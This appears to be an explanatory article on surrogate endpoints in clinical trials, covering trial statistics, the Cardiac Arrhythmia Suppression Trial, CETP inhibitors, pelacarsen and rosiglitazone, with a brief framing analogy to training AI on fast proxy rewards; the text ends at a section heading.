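# Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials and what they imply for training AI on fast proxies

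## What a surrogate endpoint is and why trials use one

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, because it is available sooner and researchers expect it to predict that outcome. Blood pressure is the usual example. People take blood pressure drugs to avoid strokes and heart attacks that may be years away, but a trial can record a fall in blood pressure within weeks, and regulators license such drugs on that fall alone. Other surrogates include cholesterol for heart disease, the amount of HIV in the blood for progression to AIDS, and tumour shrinkage for cancer survival.

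Surrogates have brought useful drugs to patients years earlier, but they have also misled doctors into prescribing drugs that killed people. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) dates the first substantive discussion of how to validate a surrogate to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when AIDS researchers badly needed markers that would give quick answers.

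AI developers work under a similar constraint. They train a model by adjusting it to increase a score, called the reward signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's judgements. Raters compare or grade the model's responses, a second model usually learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards responses with high predicted ratings. A rater can judge a reply in a minute or so, but it may take months to see whether the advice helped the user. Some researchers argue that machine learning favours easily measured goals in general. Like trials that use surrogate endpoints, this kind of training relies on a quick measurement because the result that matters arrives late. In either field, one can call the quick measurement a fast proxy and the delayed result a slow outcome.

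### Endpoints, biomarkers and surrogates

An endpoint is a precisely defined variable that investigators analyse to answer a trial's question. The definition specifies what they assess, when, and with which instrument. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, shares a vocabulary for trials with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a clinical endpoint as a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Examples include death, stroke, walking distance, and a patient's own rating of pain. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a bodily process or of the body's response to treatment, and by definition it does not measure how a patient feels, functions or survives. A biomarker becomes a surrogate endpoint when a trial uses it as a substitute for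 the clinical endpoint.

Blood pressure fits these definitions well. Lowering a raised blood pressure gives a person no immediate benefit, and its whole value lies in preventing later strokes and heart attacks (Ellenberg, 1993, *Surrogate endpoints*). Surrogates outside drug trials, however, need not be biomarkers. In a trial of a programme to change people's habits, investigators might count the portions of fruit and vegetables participants eat instead of their heart attacks (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogate endpoints in trials*).

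The FDA-NIH group sorts surrogates by the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate, such as blood pressure, has a clear mechanism and strong trial data, and a company can get ordinary approval based on it without showing the clinical benefit directly. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a good rationale but not enough data, and can support only accelerated approval, a faster US route that relies on later trials to confirm the benefit. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.

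The FDA's approval of baxdrostat in May 2026 shows what that status means in practice. The drug is the first of a new class that blocks production of aldosterone, a hormone that raises blood pressure by making the kidneys retain salt and water (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Update*, 2026). In the main trial, BaxHTN, 796 people whose blood pressure had stayed high on at least two other drugs took baxdrostat or a placebo for 12 weeks. The primary endpoint was the change in seated systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading (Patient Care Online, 2026). The drug's official label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), states that lowering blood pressure reduces the risk of strokes and heart attacks, but also that no controlled trials have demonstrated such a reduction with this drug. A doctor who prescribes baxdrostat to prevent a stroke is therefore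 relying on its effect on blood pressure, the surrogate.

### How a trial measures a treatment effect

Randomisation means investigators assign patients to the treatment or a control group by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so if their outcomes later differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the treatment is the likely cause. That difference in outcomes is the treatment effect.

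Investigators express a treatment's effect in several ways. Relative risk is the share of treated patients who have the event divided by the share of control patients who do. If 8 in 100 treated patients and 10 in 100 controls have a stroke, the relative risk is 0.8. A hazard ratio makes a similar comparison between the rates at which events occur over time, which matters when patients enter a trial on different dates or drop out early. A hazard ratio below 1 means that events occurred at a lower rate under treatment. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if the study were repeated many times.

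*Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants. It counted major cardiovascular events, meaning strokes, heart attacks and other ischaemic heart disease, and heart failure that led to death or a hospital stay. Among people who already had cardiovascular disease, the groups with the greater fall in blood pressure had 36.0 events per 1,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), and the comparison groups had 39.7, a ratio of about 0.91. A statistical model that compared patients within each trial and scaled the result to a 5 mm Hg fall in systolic pressure gave a hazard ratio of 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.92. The whole interval is below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the benefit.

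### Why surrogates tempt: the arithmetic

Suppose a drug really does cut the death rate by a fifth, a hazard ratio of 0.8. The investigators want an 80% chance of detecting this (statisticians call that chance the power of the trial), and they accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none. With two equal groups and *d* deaths in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which is the typical size of the chance error in it, is about 2/√*d*. To satisfy both requirements, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors away from zero; the 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Setting the size of ln 0.8 equal to 2.8 × 2/√*d* and solving gives:

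*d* = 4 × 7.84 / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 630 deaths

The formula gives the number of deaths needed, so the trial has to be large enough or long enough for about 630 people to die. If 3% of the participants die each year, that takes 630 / 0.03 = 21,000 patient-years, or roughly 4,200 people followed for five years. Smaller effects require many more events, because the formula divides by the square of the effect. A hazard ratio of 0.9, which is about what Adler and colleagues found for major cardiovascular events with a 5 mm Hg fall, would need some 2,800 events. At 3% a year, testing a single drug would take around 94,000 patient-years.

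Now suppose the same drug shifts a biomarker by half a standard deviation, that is, by half the typical spread between patients. Every patient supplies a reading, whether or not anything bad happens to them. The corresponding formula is:

*n* = 2 × 7.84 / 0.5² ≈ 63 patients per group

If the marker responds within 12 weeks, the marker trial needs 126 people for 12 weeks, or about 29 patient-years. The mortality trial needs roughly 700 times as many patient-years.

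The smaller trials that surrogates allow will miss most harms that are rare or slow to appear. BaxHTN was several times larger than the minimum, but 796 people for 12 weeks still come to fewer than 200 patient-years. At 3% mortality a year, we would expect five or six deaths in the whole trial, far too few to tell whether a drug prevents deaths or causes them. The longer-term safety data on the baxdrostat label come from 364 patients who took the drug for ten or eleven months on average, with no control group.

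Surrogates also vary in how much they reduce a trial's size and length. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) discusses a trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer. Counting symptomatic disease or deaths could have required more than 50,000 men. The investigators instead counted cancers found by biopsy within seven years, which cut the number of men by a factor of three but still meant a long trial. With this endpoint, there was also a risk that the drug would prevent many positive biopsies without preventing any deaths, because about 30% of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms and fewer than 3% develop a fatal one.

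Surrogates also have advantages besides making trials smaller and faster. Ellenberg notes that many elderly cancer patients die of something else, and that many others go on to further treatments when the first one fails, both of which make it harder to compare survival between treatments. *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, adds an ethical reason for conditions that already have effective drugs. Investigators cannot leave patients with high blood pressure on a placebo for years to measure how many have strokes.

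Shorter trials also save money. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), a think tank's case for better surrogates, puts the cost of each extra year of a trial at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, since the company pays for the trial while its patent runs down. The essay also cites a 2015 study in which blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours. The FDA relied on surrogates for 92% of blood cancer approvals, compared with 53% for solid tumours. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways that might attract investment, so surrogates probably do not explain the whole gap, but companies likely do respond to shorter trials.

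Surrogates are therefore common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* counts more than 200 entries in the FDA's public table of surrogates that have supported an approval or could. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 randomised trials from 2005 and 2006. Of these, 17% had a surrogate as the primary endpoint, and only a third of the reports on those surrogate trials discussed whether the surrogate had been validated. Ciani and colleagues also cite a comparison in which surrogate trials reported treatment effects more than 40% larger than those in trials with patient-relevant outcomes. The confidence interval runs from 5% to 104%, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

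### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that blood pressure "predicts" stroke may mean any of three things. The weakest is that people with higher blood pressure go on to have more strokes. Researchers can establish this by measuring blood pressure in a large population and recording who later has a stroke, without testing a treatment.

A stronger claim is that changing the marker changes the outcome. Observational data alone can't establish this, because age or diet might raise blood pressure and separately cause strokes. Randomised trials provide better evidence, but they assign people to drugs rather than to blood pressures, and every drug has other effects on the body. For blood pressure, the evidence is that drugs from many classes, with different mechanisms, all reduce cardiovascular events. This suggests, as the baxdrostat label states, that the fall in pressure is largely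 responsible, rather than some other property of the drugs.

To judge a new drug by a marker, a regulator also needs to know that the drug's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome. Only then is the marker a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets wrote, in a phrase the field still repeats, "A correlate does not a surrogate make." A new drug might lower blood pressure, prevent some strokes by doing so, and cause heart attacks through a mechanism nobody had looked for. Ellenberg noted that a surrogate suited to one class of drugs may fail for a class that works differently. The standard cautionary example is a group of drugs given to patients after a heart attack. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which strongly predict sudden death, but raised mortality.

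Fever, for example, is a sign of serious infection and so predicts a bad outcome, although in most patients the fever itself does not cause the damage. An antibiotic that clears the infection also lowers the temperature, so among antibiotics the fall in temperature is a fair guide to recovery. Paracetamol lowers the temperature without treating the infection. The thermometer reading is equally accurate in both cases, but whether it can stand in for recovery depends on how the drug lowered the temperature.

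International guidance for drug trials reflects these distinctions. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* summarises the criteria of the International Conference on Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators. The link between the marker and the outcome should be biologically plausible, population studies should show that the marker predicts the outcome, and trials should show that treatment effects on the marker correspond to effects on the outcome. The trial evidence is the hardest to get because it requires the long trials that the surrogate was supposed to replace.

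Blood pressure has that evidence, but it is still an imperfect surrogate. Lassere and colleagues used 18 trials comparing a blood pressure drug with placebo or no treatment to test how well the fall in pressure predicted the reduction in strokes. Differences in systolic pressure accounted for about 41% of the variation between trials, and differences in diastolic pressure (the lower number) for about 64%. For deaths, they could not identify any fall in pressure that would reliably predict a benefit. The FDA-NIH group still lists blood pressure as a validated surrogate for both stroke and mortality. A larger analysis of 123 trials, which appears as a model citation in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, found that deaths fell in proportion to the pressure reduction, though the statistical evidence was weaker than for strokes. The pooled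 trials of Adler and colleagues suggest a reason for this difference. A 5 mm Hg fall cut the risk of stroke by 13% but the risk of cardiovascular death by only 5%, so a trial large enough to show the effect on strokes can easily be too small to show the effect on deaths.

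## The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that the heart drugs mentioned earlier, which suppressed irregular beats, raised mortality. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the trial between 1987 and 1991 to find out whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would help patients live longer. Doctors were already widely prescribing two of the three drugs when the first results came in.

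### Why doctors treated extra heartbeats

A heart attack destroys part of the heart muscle by cutting off its blood supply. Many survivors then have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, before the next normal beat is due. Patients often don't notice these beats, but a portable recorder called a Holter monitor can count them. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. About half of those deaths were sudden, presumably because the heart had gone into a lethal rhythm.

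Survivors with these rhythm disturbances had two to four times the risk of dying. Researchers had considered that a badly damaged heart might cause both the extra beats and the sudden deaths. But according to the registry entry for the pilot study, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, complex extra beats seemed to add to the risk independently of the damage. Doctors therefore had decent evidence that the beats predicted death, and they inferred that suppressing them would prevent it.

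There were already reasons for doubt. Several trials had each followed at least 100 patients on rhythm drugs after a heart attack, and none had found a significant reduction in deaths. The institute's planners could discount these results because the trials were mostly small and might have used the wrong drugs, doses or patients. Only beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, had been shown to save lives, and they might have done so in some way other than by correcting the heart's rhythm.

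Researchers who relied on the surrogate could also overlook a useful drug. John Hampton, a British doctor who ran trials in this period, recalled in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library that his team lost interest in beta-blockers after finding that they had little or no effect on arrhythmias. The team turned to lorcainide, a relative of the drugs in CAST, and in 1980 began a trial in which 95 patients received either lorcainide or a placebo within an hour of admission to a coronary care unit. Lorcainide reduced serious arrhythmias, but nine of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo.

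Hampton and his colleagues attributed the deaths to chance, partly because they had not specified mortality as an endpoint. If the drug had no effect, a split that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. Several journals rejected the paper, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results did not appear until 1993.

### The pilot study

The institute began planning a pilot study in 1982, and doctors recruited 502 patients between 1983 and 1985. They assigned about 100 each to encainide, flecainide, moricizine, imipramine or placebo and followed them for a year. A treatment counted as effective in a patient if it cut single extra beats by more than 70% and runs of consecutive extra beats by more than 90%. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) reports success rates of 83% for flecainide, 70% for encainide, 66% for moricizine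 and 52% for imipramine. The rate on placebo was 37%, because extra beats fluctuate and tended to become rarer over the year without treatment.

The drugs also looked safe. Adverse effects seemed less common on encainide and flecainide than on placebo, and more than 70% of the patients who started the follow-up phase on encainide, flecainide or moricizine were still taking them at the end. Within the year, 19% of the placebo group had a serious event that a doctor could have blamed on a rhythm drug, such as death, heart failure or a worse arrhythmia. Without a control group, it would have been very hard to tell harm caused by a drug from harm caused by the disease.

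The pilot was too small to show whether the drugs saved lives. At a death rate of 8 to 15% a year, we would expect roughly 40 to 75 deaths across all five groups. Detecting a one-fifth reduction in mortality would take about 630 deaths even with only two groups, as calculated in the previous section. The pilot did show that doctors could recruit such patients, adjust their doses using heart recordings, and keep them on treatment. Based on that, the institute went ahead with a full trial of encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

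### How the trial worked

CAST began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients. Participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour that caused few or no symptoms. Their average age was 61. Their average ejection fraction (the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out) was 40%, compared with a normal level of 55% or more.

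Before randomisation, patients openly took one or more of the drugs while doctors adjusted the treatment and checked its effect with a Holter monitor. The target was a reduction of about 80% in extra beats or 90% in runs of them. The investigators randomised only patients for whom a drug met the target, assigning them either to continue on that drug or to switch to a matching placebo. From then on, neither patient nor doctor knew which one the patient was taking. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the open phase, and 1,727 of them (75%) had responded and been randomised.

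The drugs had therefore already suppressed extra beats, the surrogate, in every patient the trial compared. If extra beats caused sudden death, these were the patients the drugs should have helped most, and a failure to suppress the beats could not explain a bad result. However, all patients in the open phase took an active drug, so investigators had no placebo group for comparing any deaths during those first weeks.

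### The results for encainide and flecainide

In April 1989 the trial's independent safety board reviewed the data and recommended stopping both drugs. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) covered 1,455 patients followed for ten months on average. A Journal Watch summary gives the death counts from the full 1991 report, which covered slightly more patients.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
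|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause, 1991 report | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the 1989 figures, the relative risk of death was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The relative risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5). J. Thomas Bigger, who chaired the trial's steering committee, told the press he was "truly stunned and shocked" (Los Angeles Times, *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*).

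In the 1991 figures, 8.3% of patients given encainide or flecainide died, compared with 3.5% of those given placebo. That difference of about 4.8 percentage points means about one extra death for every 21 patients treated for ten months. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 89 deaths, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 14 to one in 41.

CAST detected the harm with so few deaths because the increase in mortality was so large. If the drugs had raised mortality by only a fifth, the formula from the previous section implies that investigators would have needed around 940 deaths to detect the increase reliably, more than ten times as many as occurred. The drugs could then easily have stayed in use.

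Ordinary medical observation had not revealed the danger either. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the manufacturers' databases on the two drugs, covering more than 3,000 patients, contained no sign of an effect this serious. The excess deaths in CAST were spread over the whole follow-up period instead of clustering just after treatment began, when a doctor might have suspected the drug. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so there was little warning before a patient died.

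### Patients who responded were at lower risk anyway

The placebo group did surprisingly well. Pratt and Moye observed that its rate of arrhythmic death was about as low as earlier trials had found in heart attack survivors without ventricular arrhythmia. One likely reason is that the open phase had selected patients with a better outlook.

A later analysis of both phases of CAST supports this, showing that a good response to the drug was a sign of a healthier patient. The 1,778 patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had 0.59 times the risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest faced by the 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. The first group's hearts also pumped better on average, and fewer of them had a history of heart failure, but the relative risk was still 0.66 after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

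This could mislead a doctor who had no control group. Patients whose extra beats disappeared on flecainide would, as a group, outlive patients whose extra beats persisted, and the doctor would naturally credit the drug. CAST avoided this error by randomising only patients whose extra beats had disappeared on the drug. Those who kept taking it died at more than twice the rate of those who stopped.

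Another analysis of the trial's data found that more frequent extra beats predicted death in patients on the active drugs but not in those on placebo. Only 26 patients on placebo died, so this is weak evidence that the link was absent, but it does suggest that the beats may have predicted death less well among responders than in the populations where researchers first studied them.

### How the drugs killed

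The electrical signal that triggers each heartbeat normally sweeps once across the heart muscle and dies out, because the muscle behind it needs a moment to recover before it can fire again. Flecainide blocks the sodium channels that carry the signal. This suppresses extra beats by making the muscle less ready to fire, but it also slows the signal. In a patch of muscle where the signal is already slow, the added delay may mean that it emerges after the surrounding muscle has recovered and sets that muscle off again. The signal then circulates instead of dying out, a process called re-entry. Re-entry can lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping.

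Ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the muscle, creates such patches. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review by Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), argues that ischaemia was probably widespread in CAST, since more than a third of the patients had not had their blocked arteries reopened or bypassed. The review *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes supporting experiments in dogs, in which flecainide provoked arrhythmias during acute ischaemia at ordinary therapeutic concentrations. These were about 20 times lower than the concentrations that provoked arrhythmias in dogs with healed heart attacks. The arrhythmia during acute ischaemia was usually ventricular fibrillation.

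Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995) provide the best evidence from the patients themselves in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*. They counted each patient's first event, whether sudden death, a non-fatal heart attack, or new or worsening angina (chest pain from ischaemia). The totals were almost identical, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal compared with 17 on placebo. If the drugs had killed by a route unrelated to ischaemia, the two groups should have had similar numbers of non-fatal events, and the extra deaths should have raised the drug group's total. Instead, the drug group had fewer non-fatal events, which suggests that the drugs turned survivable episodes into fatal ones.

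This argument assumes that the sudden deaths began with ischaemia. The 1991 report casts some doubt on that, because it found no difference between the groups in non-fatal heart attacks or angina, and it described the mechanism as unknown. Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues provide a further clue in *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*. They separated patients by whether their original heart attack had left a mark called a Q wave on the heart recording. Attacks that leave no Q wave tend to damage less muscle, but more of the surviving muscle may still be short of blood. In patients without a Q wave, the drugs multiplied the risk of death or cardiac arrest by 8.7, compared with 1.7 in the others. The larger figure is very imprecise, because only 1% of the placebo patients without a Q wave, or about two people, died or had a cardiac arrest.

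Arrhythmia also didn't cause all the deaths. In the 1991 report, 43 patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo, and another 17 died of other heart problems, compared with 5 on placebo. Most of these other deaths followed a new heart attack that left the heart unable to pump enough blood. Flecainide weakens the heart's contractions, which may have made such attacks harder to survive.

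If ischaemia was the main danger, flecainide might be safe for other patients, and doctors still prescribe it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. In *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025) argue that guidelines applied the CAST result too broadly by warning against the drug in nearly all structural heart disease. In one comparison they cite, 9.1% of patients with stable coronary disease on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% on a different class of rhythm drug. The comparison was not randomised, however, and doctors may well have given flecainide to the healthier patients. In another large cohort, patients with obstructed coronary arteries did worse on flecainide and related drugs than on the alternatives.

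### The second phase, with moricizine

Moricizine had shown no significant excess of deaths by April 1989, but only 272 patients had entered that part of the trial. The investigators continued the trial with moricizine alone, under a revised protocol known as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains the changes. The investigators enrolled patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, who were within 90 days of a heart attack and had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. They also allowed a higher dose and added a placebo group to the early phase, in which doctors had previously given the drugs openly.

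That last change exposed the harm. Patients starting moricizine died at a higher rate in the first two weeks than those on placebo. Under the original design, those deaths would have fallen in the open phase, which had no placebo group for comparison. The investigators, who also saw little chance that the drug would prove beneficial in the long run, stopped the trial in 1991. They concluded that the treatment was "not only ineffective but also harmful", as quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). The case for harm rests on the first two weeks, because by the end of the long-term phase there had been 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce.

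### Prescribing before and after

The FDA approved flecainide in 1985. It reached the market in 1986, and encainide followed in 1987. According to an editorial by Maloney (1989), *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the labelling covered life-threatening arrhythmias, and also milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. The manufacturers marketed the drugs vigorously, with advertisements that played down their tendency to cause arrhythmias, and doctors used them widely to suppress benign extra beats. When the trial's results came out in April 1989, about 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs. FDA officials believed that most of them did not have life-threatening arrhythmias.

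The FDA and the manufacturers immediately urged doctors to use the drugs only for life-threatening cases. Many doctors first heard the news from newspapers or frightened patients, and Maloney records their anger. In October an FDA advisory committee voted seven to three to apply the same restriction to propafenone and indecainide, two related drugs that CAST had not tested, according to The Pink Sheet's *LILLY DECABID AND KNOLL RYTHMOL USE SHOULD BE LIMITED TO LIFETHREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS*.

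Sales of encainide, flecainide and their close relatives fell by 75%, as Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) report in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*. These drugs had made up at most a fifth of the market for the broader class of sodium channel blockers. Sales of the whole class fell by only 12% in 1990, so prescribing of the older drugs in the class seems to have stayed roughly steady. No trial like CAST had tested the older drugs' effect on survival.

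The death toll from this prescribing is uncertain. If all 200,000 users had faced the same added risk as the patients in CAST, the drugs would have caused nearly 10,000 deaths in ten months. But many users had never had a heart attack, and some took the drugs for rhythm problems in the upper chambers of the heart, so the true figure was probably much lower.

The writer Thomas Moore made a far more dramatic claim in his book *Deadly Medicine*, comparing the drugs' death toll to the lives lost in a war. Anderson and colleagues tested this claim against national death rates from coronary disease. They fitted a straight line to the rates from 1982 to 1991 and looked for a rise above it while sales of the drugs were high, but the rate fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 110 in 1988 and 103 in 1990. They concluded that the data ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year.

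That method can't rule out a smaller death toll. In a country of about 245 million people, 2,000 extra deaths a year would have raised the death rate by less than one per 100,000, while the national rate was already falling by four or five per 100,000 each year. The researchers also weren't complete outsiders, since Pratt had chaired the FDA advisory committee that reviewed the related drugs in 1989.

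Hampton writes of "tens of thousands" of early deaths that doctors might have avoided by pooling the results of earlier trials as they came in. He takes this figure from two other articles, and it covers rhythm drugs in general, including those that hospitals gave during the heart attack itself. Before CAST reported, one review from 1988 had pooled 14 trials and found that the odds of early death were about a third higher on the drugs. The confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase, so the evidence of harm was not yet conclusive.

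## How a drug can improve the surrogate and harm the patient

Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats but raised mortality. Fleming and DeMets discuss this case alongside others from heart failure, AIDS, cancer and osteoporosis, and use causal diagrams to classify them. In each diagram, arrows lead from the disease to the clinical outcome, but the positions of the surrogate and the treatment differ between diagrams.

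A surrogate is most likely to work when there is a single causal chain, in which the disease changes the surrogate, the surrogate changes the outcome, and the treatment acts only on the surrogate. A drug then can't help or hurt the patient without changing the surrogate.

Even in this ideal case, a trial can get the size of the benefit wrong, because the change in the marker may be too small or too brief to matter. The Concorde trial may be an example. It compared starting the HIV drug zidovudine immediately with waiting for symptoms, in 1,749 infected people who felt well. Immediate treatment kept the count of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys, 30 to 35 cells per cubic millimetre higher. Over three years, 175 people in the immediate group developed AIDS or a related illness or died, compared with 171 in the group that waited.

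The four failure diagrams each break the chain somewhere:

- The marker is a by-product of the disease and does not lead to the outcome.
- The disease reaches the outcome by several paths, and the drug acts only on the one that runs through the marker.
- The drug acts on the disease by a path that the marker does not register.
- The drug affects the outcome through some mechanism that has nothing to do with the disease.

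The diagrams omit a fifth possibility, that the marker tracks the outcome only within a certain range and the treatment pushes the marker outside that range.

The first two failures, by themselves, make a drug useless. A drug can leave patients worse off than a placebo would only if it does damage that the marker doesn't reflect or drives the marker to a dangerous level. Real cases often combine several of these failures, and Fleming and DeMets call their own classification of the cases speculation because, even in hindsight, nobody fully understood the diseases or the drugs.

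### A marker that is only a sign

If a third factor causes both the marker and the outcome, a drug that changes the marker leaves the real cause in place.

HDL cholesterol probably works this way. Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). LDL deposits cholesterol in artery walls, and both trials and genetic studies show that it causes heart disease. HDL carries cholesterol back towards the liver, and people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into the particles that become LDL, so a drug that blocks CETP raises HDL. Drug companies became interested in blocking CETP after researchers in Japan found families with CETP mutations and very high HDL.

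*Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* (Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein, 2021) reviews the outcome trials of four such drugs. Of the four, dalcetrapib best isolated the effect of raising HDL because it barely changed LDL or blood pressure. Its trial enrolled 15,871 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a similar emergency. HDL rose by 31 to 40% on the drug, compared with 4 to 11% on placebo. After a median of 31 months, the hazard ratio for major cardiovascular events was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.16), and the safety board stopped the trial for futility. Genetic studies are consistent with this result: people born with variants that change only HDL have no unusual risk of heart disease.

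A third drug, evacetrapib, also failed to reduce events in a trial of 12,092 patients. The fourth, anacetrapib, reduced the share of patients who had an event from 11.8% to 10.8% in a trial of 30,449. Anacetrapib more than doubles HDL, but it also lowers LDL, and Nurmohamed and colleagues argue that the fall in LDL accounts for the whole benefit. Two of the three reviewers have an interest in that conclusion because they work for the company developing obicetrapib, a newer CETP blocker designed to lower LDL, but the dalcetrapib result does not depend on their argument.

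A more recent candidate is lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle whose level people largely inherit. According to CNN's *Experimental drug fails to reduce heart risks despite lowering harmful cholesterol*, people with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as those with the lowest. In November 2026 researchers reported the first large outcome trial of pelacarsen, a drug designed to lower lipoprotein(a). The trial, described in HealthDay's *AHA* (2026), gave about 8,300 patients with cardiovascular disease either pelacarsen or a placebo for a median of 4.7 years. After 12 months the median lipoprotein(a) level was 64 nanomoles per litre on pelacarsen and 233 on placebo. Over the whole trial, however, 12.3% of patients on pelacarsen and 12.1% of those on placebo had a major cardiovascular event.

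Lipoprotein(a) may therefore be a marker for something else, but cardiologists quoted in NPR's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) offer other explanations. Patients may need treatment for longer, or before their arteries harden, or the drug may help only those with higher levels. The last explanation looks doubtful, because among patients who started with at least 90 milligrams per decilitre, the event rate was 12.3% in both groups. Timing is harder to rule out, because people who inherit a high level have it from birth, and five years of treatment in later life may not undo the damage.

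### One path among several

Rosiglitazone, a drug for type 2 diabetes, lowers blood sugar. Trials usually track this with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average blood sugar over two or three months. High blood sugar damages small blood vessels, and in the eye this can cause blindness. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes a trial in which 1,441 people with diabetes received either tight or ordinary blood sugar control. Over about six years, tight control reduced visual impairment and the need for laser surgery.

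But heart attacks also depend on LDL, blood pressure and clotting, which a glucose drug may not affect or may make worse. DeMets lists among his general concerns that a surrogate may track one clinical outcome and not another.

As Ciani and colleagues recount, the FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999 and European regulators followed in 2000, after short trials showed that it improved blood glucose and HbA1c. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials and found 86 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 in the smaller comparison groups. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on the drug, with a confidence interval from 3% to 98%. Most of these trials were short and were not designed to study heart attacks. Because there were so few heart attacks, the result also depended on how the analysts handled trials that had none.

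The RECORD trial was designed to test whether rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar as safely as older diabetes drugs did. It followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. All of them were already taking one of two older drugs, and the investigators added either rosiglitazone or the other older drug. The hazard ratio for rosiglitazone was 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) for the primary endpoint, cardiovascular death or hospital admission, and 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27) for heart failure.

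The accepted explanation for the heart failure is that rosiglitazone makes the kidneys retain salt and water, which overloads a weak heart. This harm does not occur through the drug's effect on blood sugar.

The heart attack evidence remains disputed. RECORD's hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63, which is consistent with both no effect and the 43% increase from the pooled trials. Doctors and patients in RECORD knew who was taking which drug, and an FDA reviewer argued that this had affected which events the investigators counted. Independent researchers later re-examined the records and reached similar totals. In 2010, European regulators suspended the drug and the FDA heavily restricted it. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

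The FDA still treats HbA1c as a validated surrogate for diabetes drugs, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* (Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025).

### A benefit the marker misses

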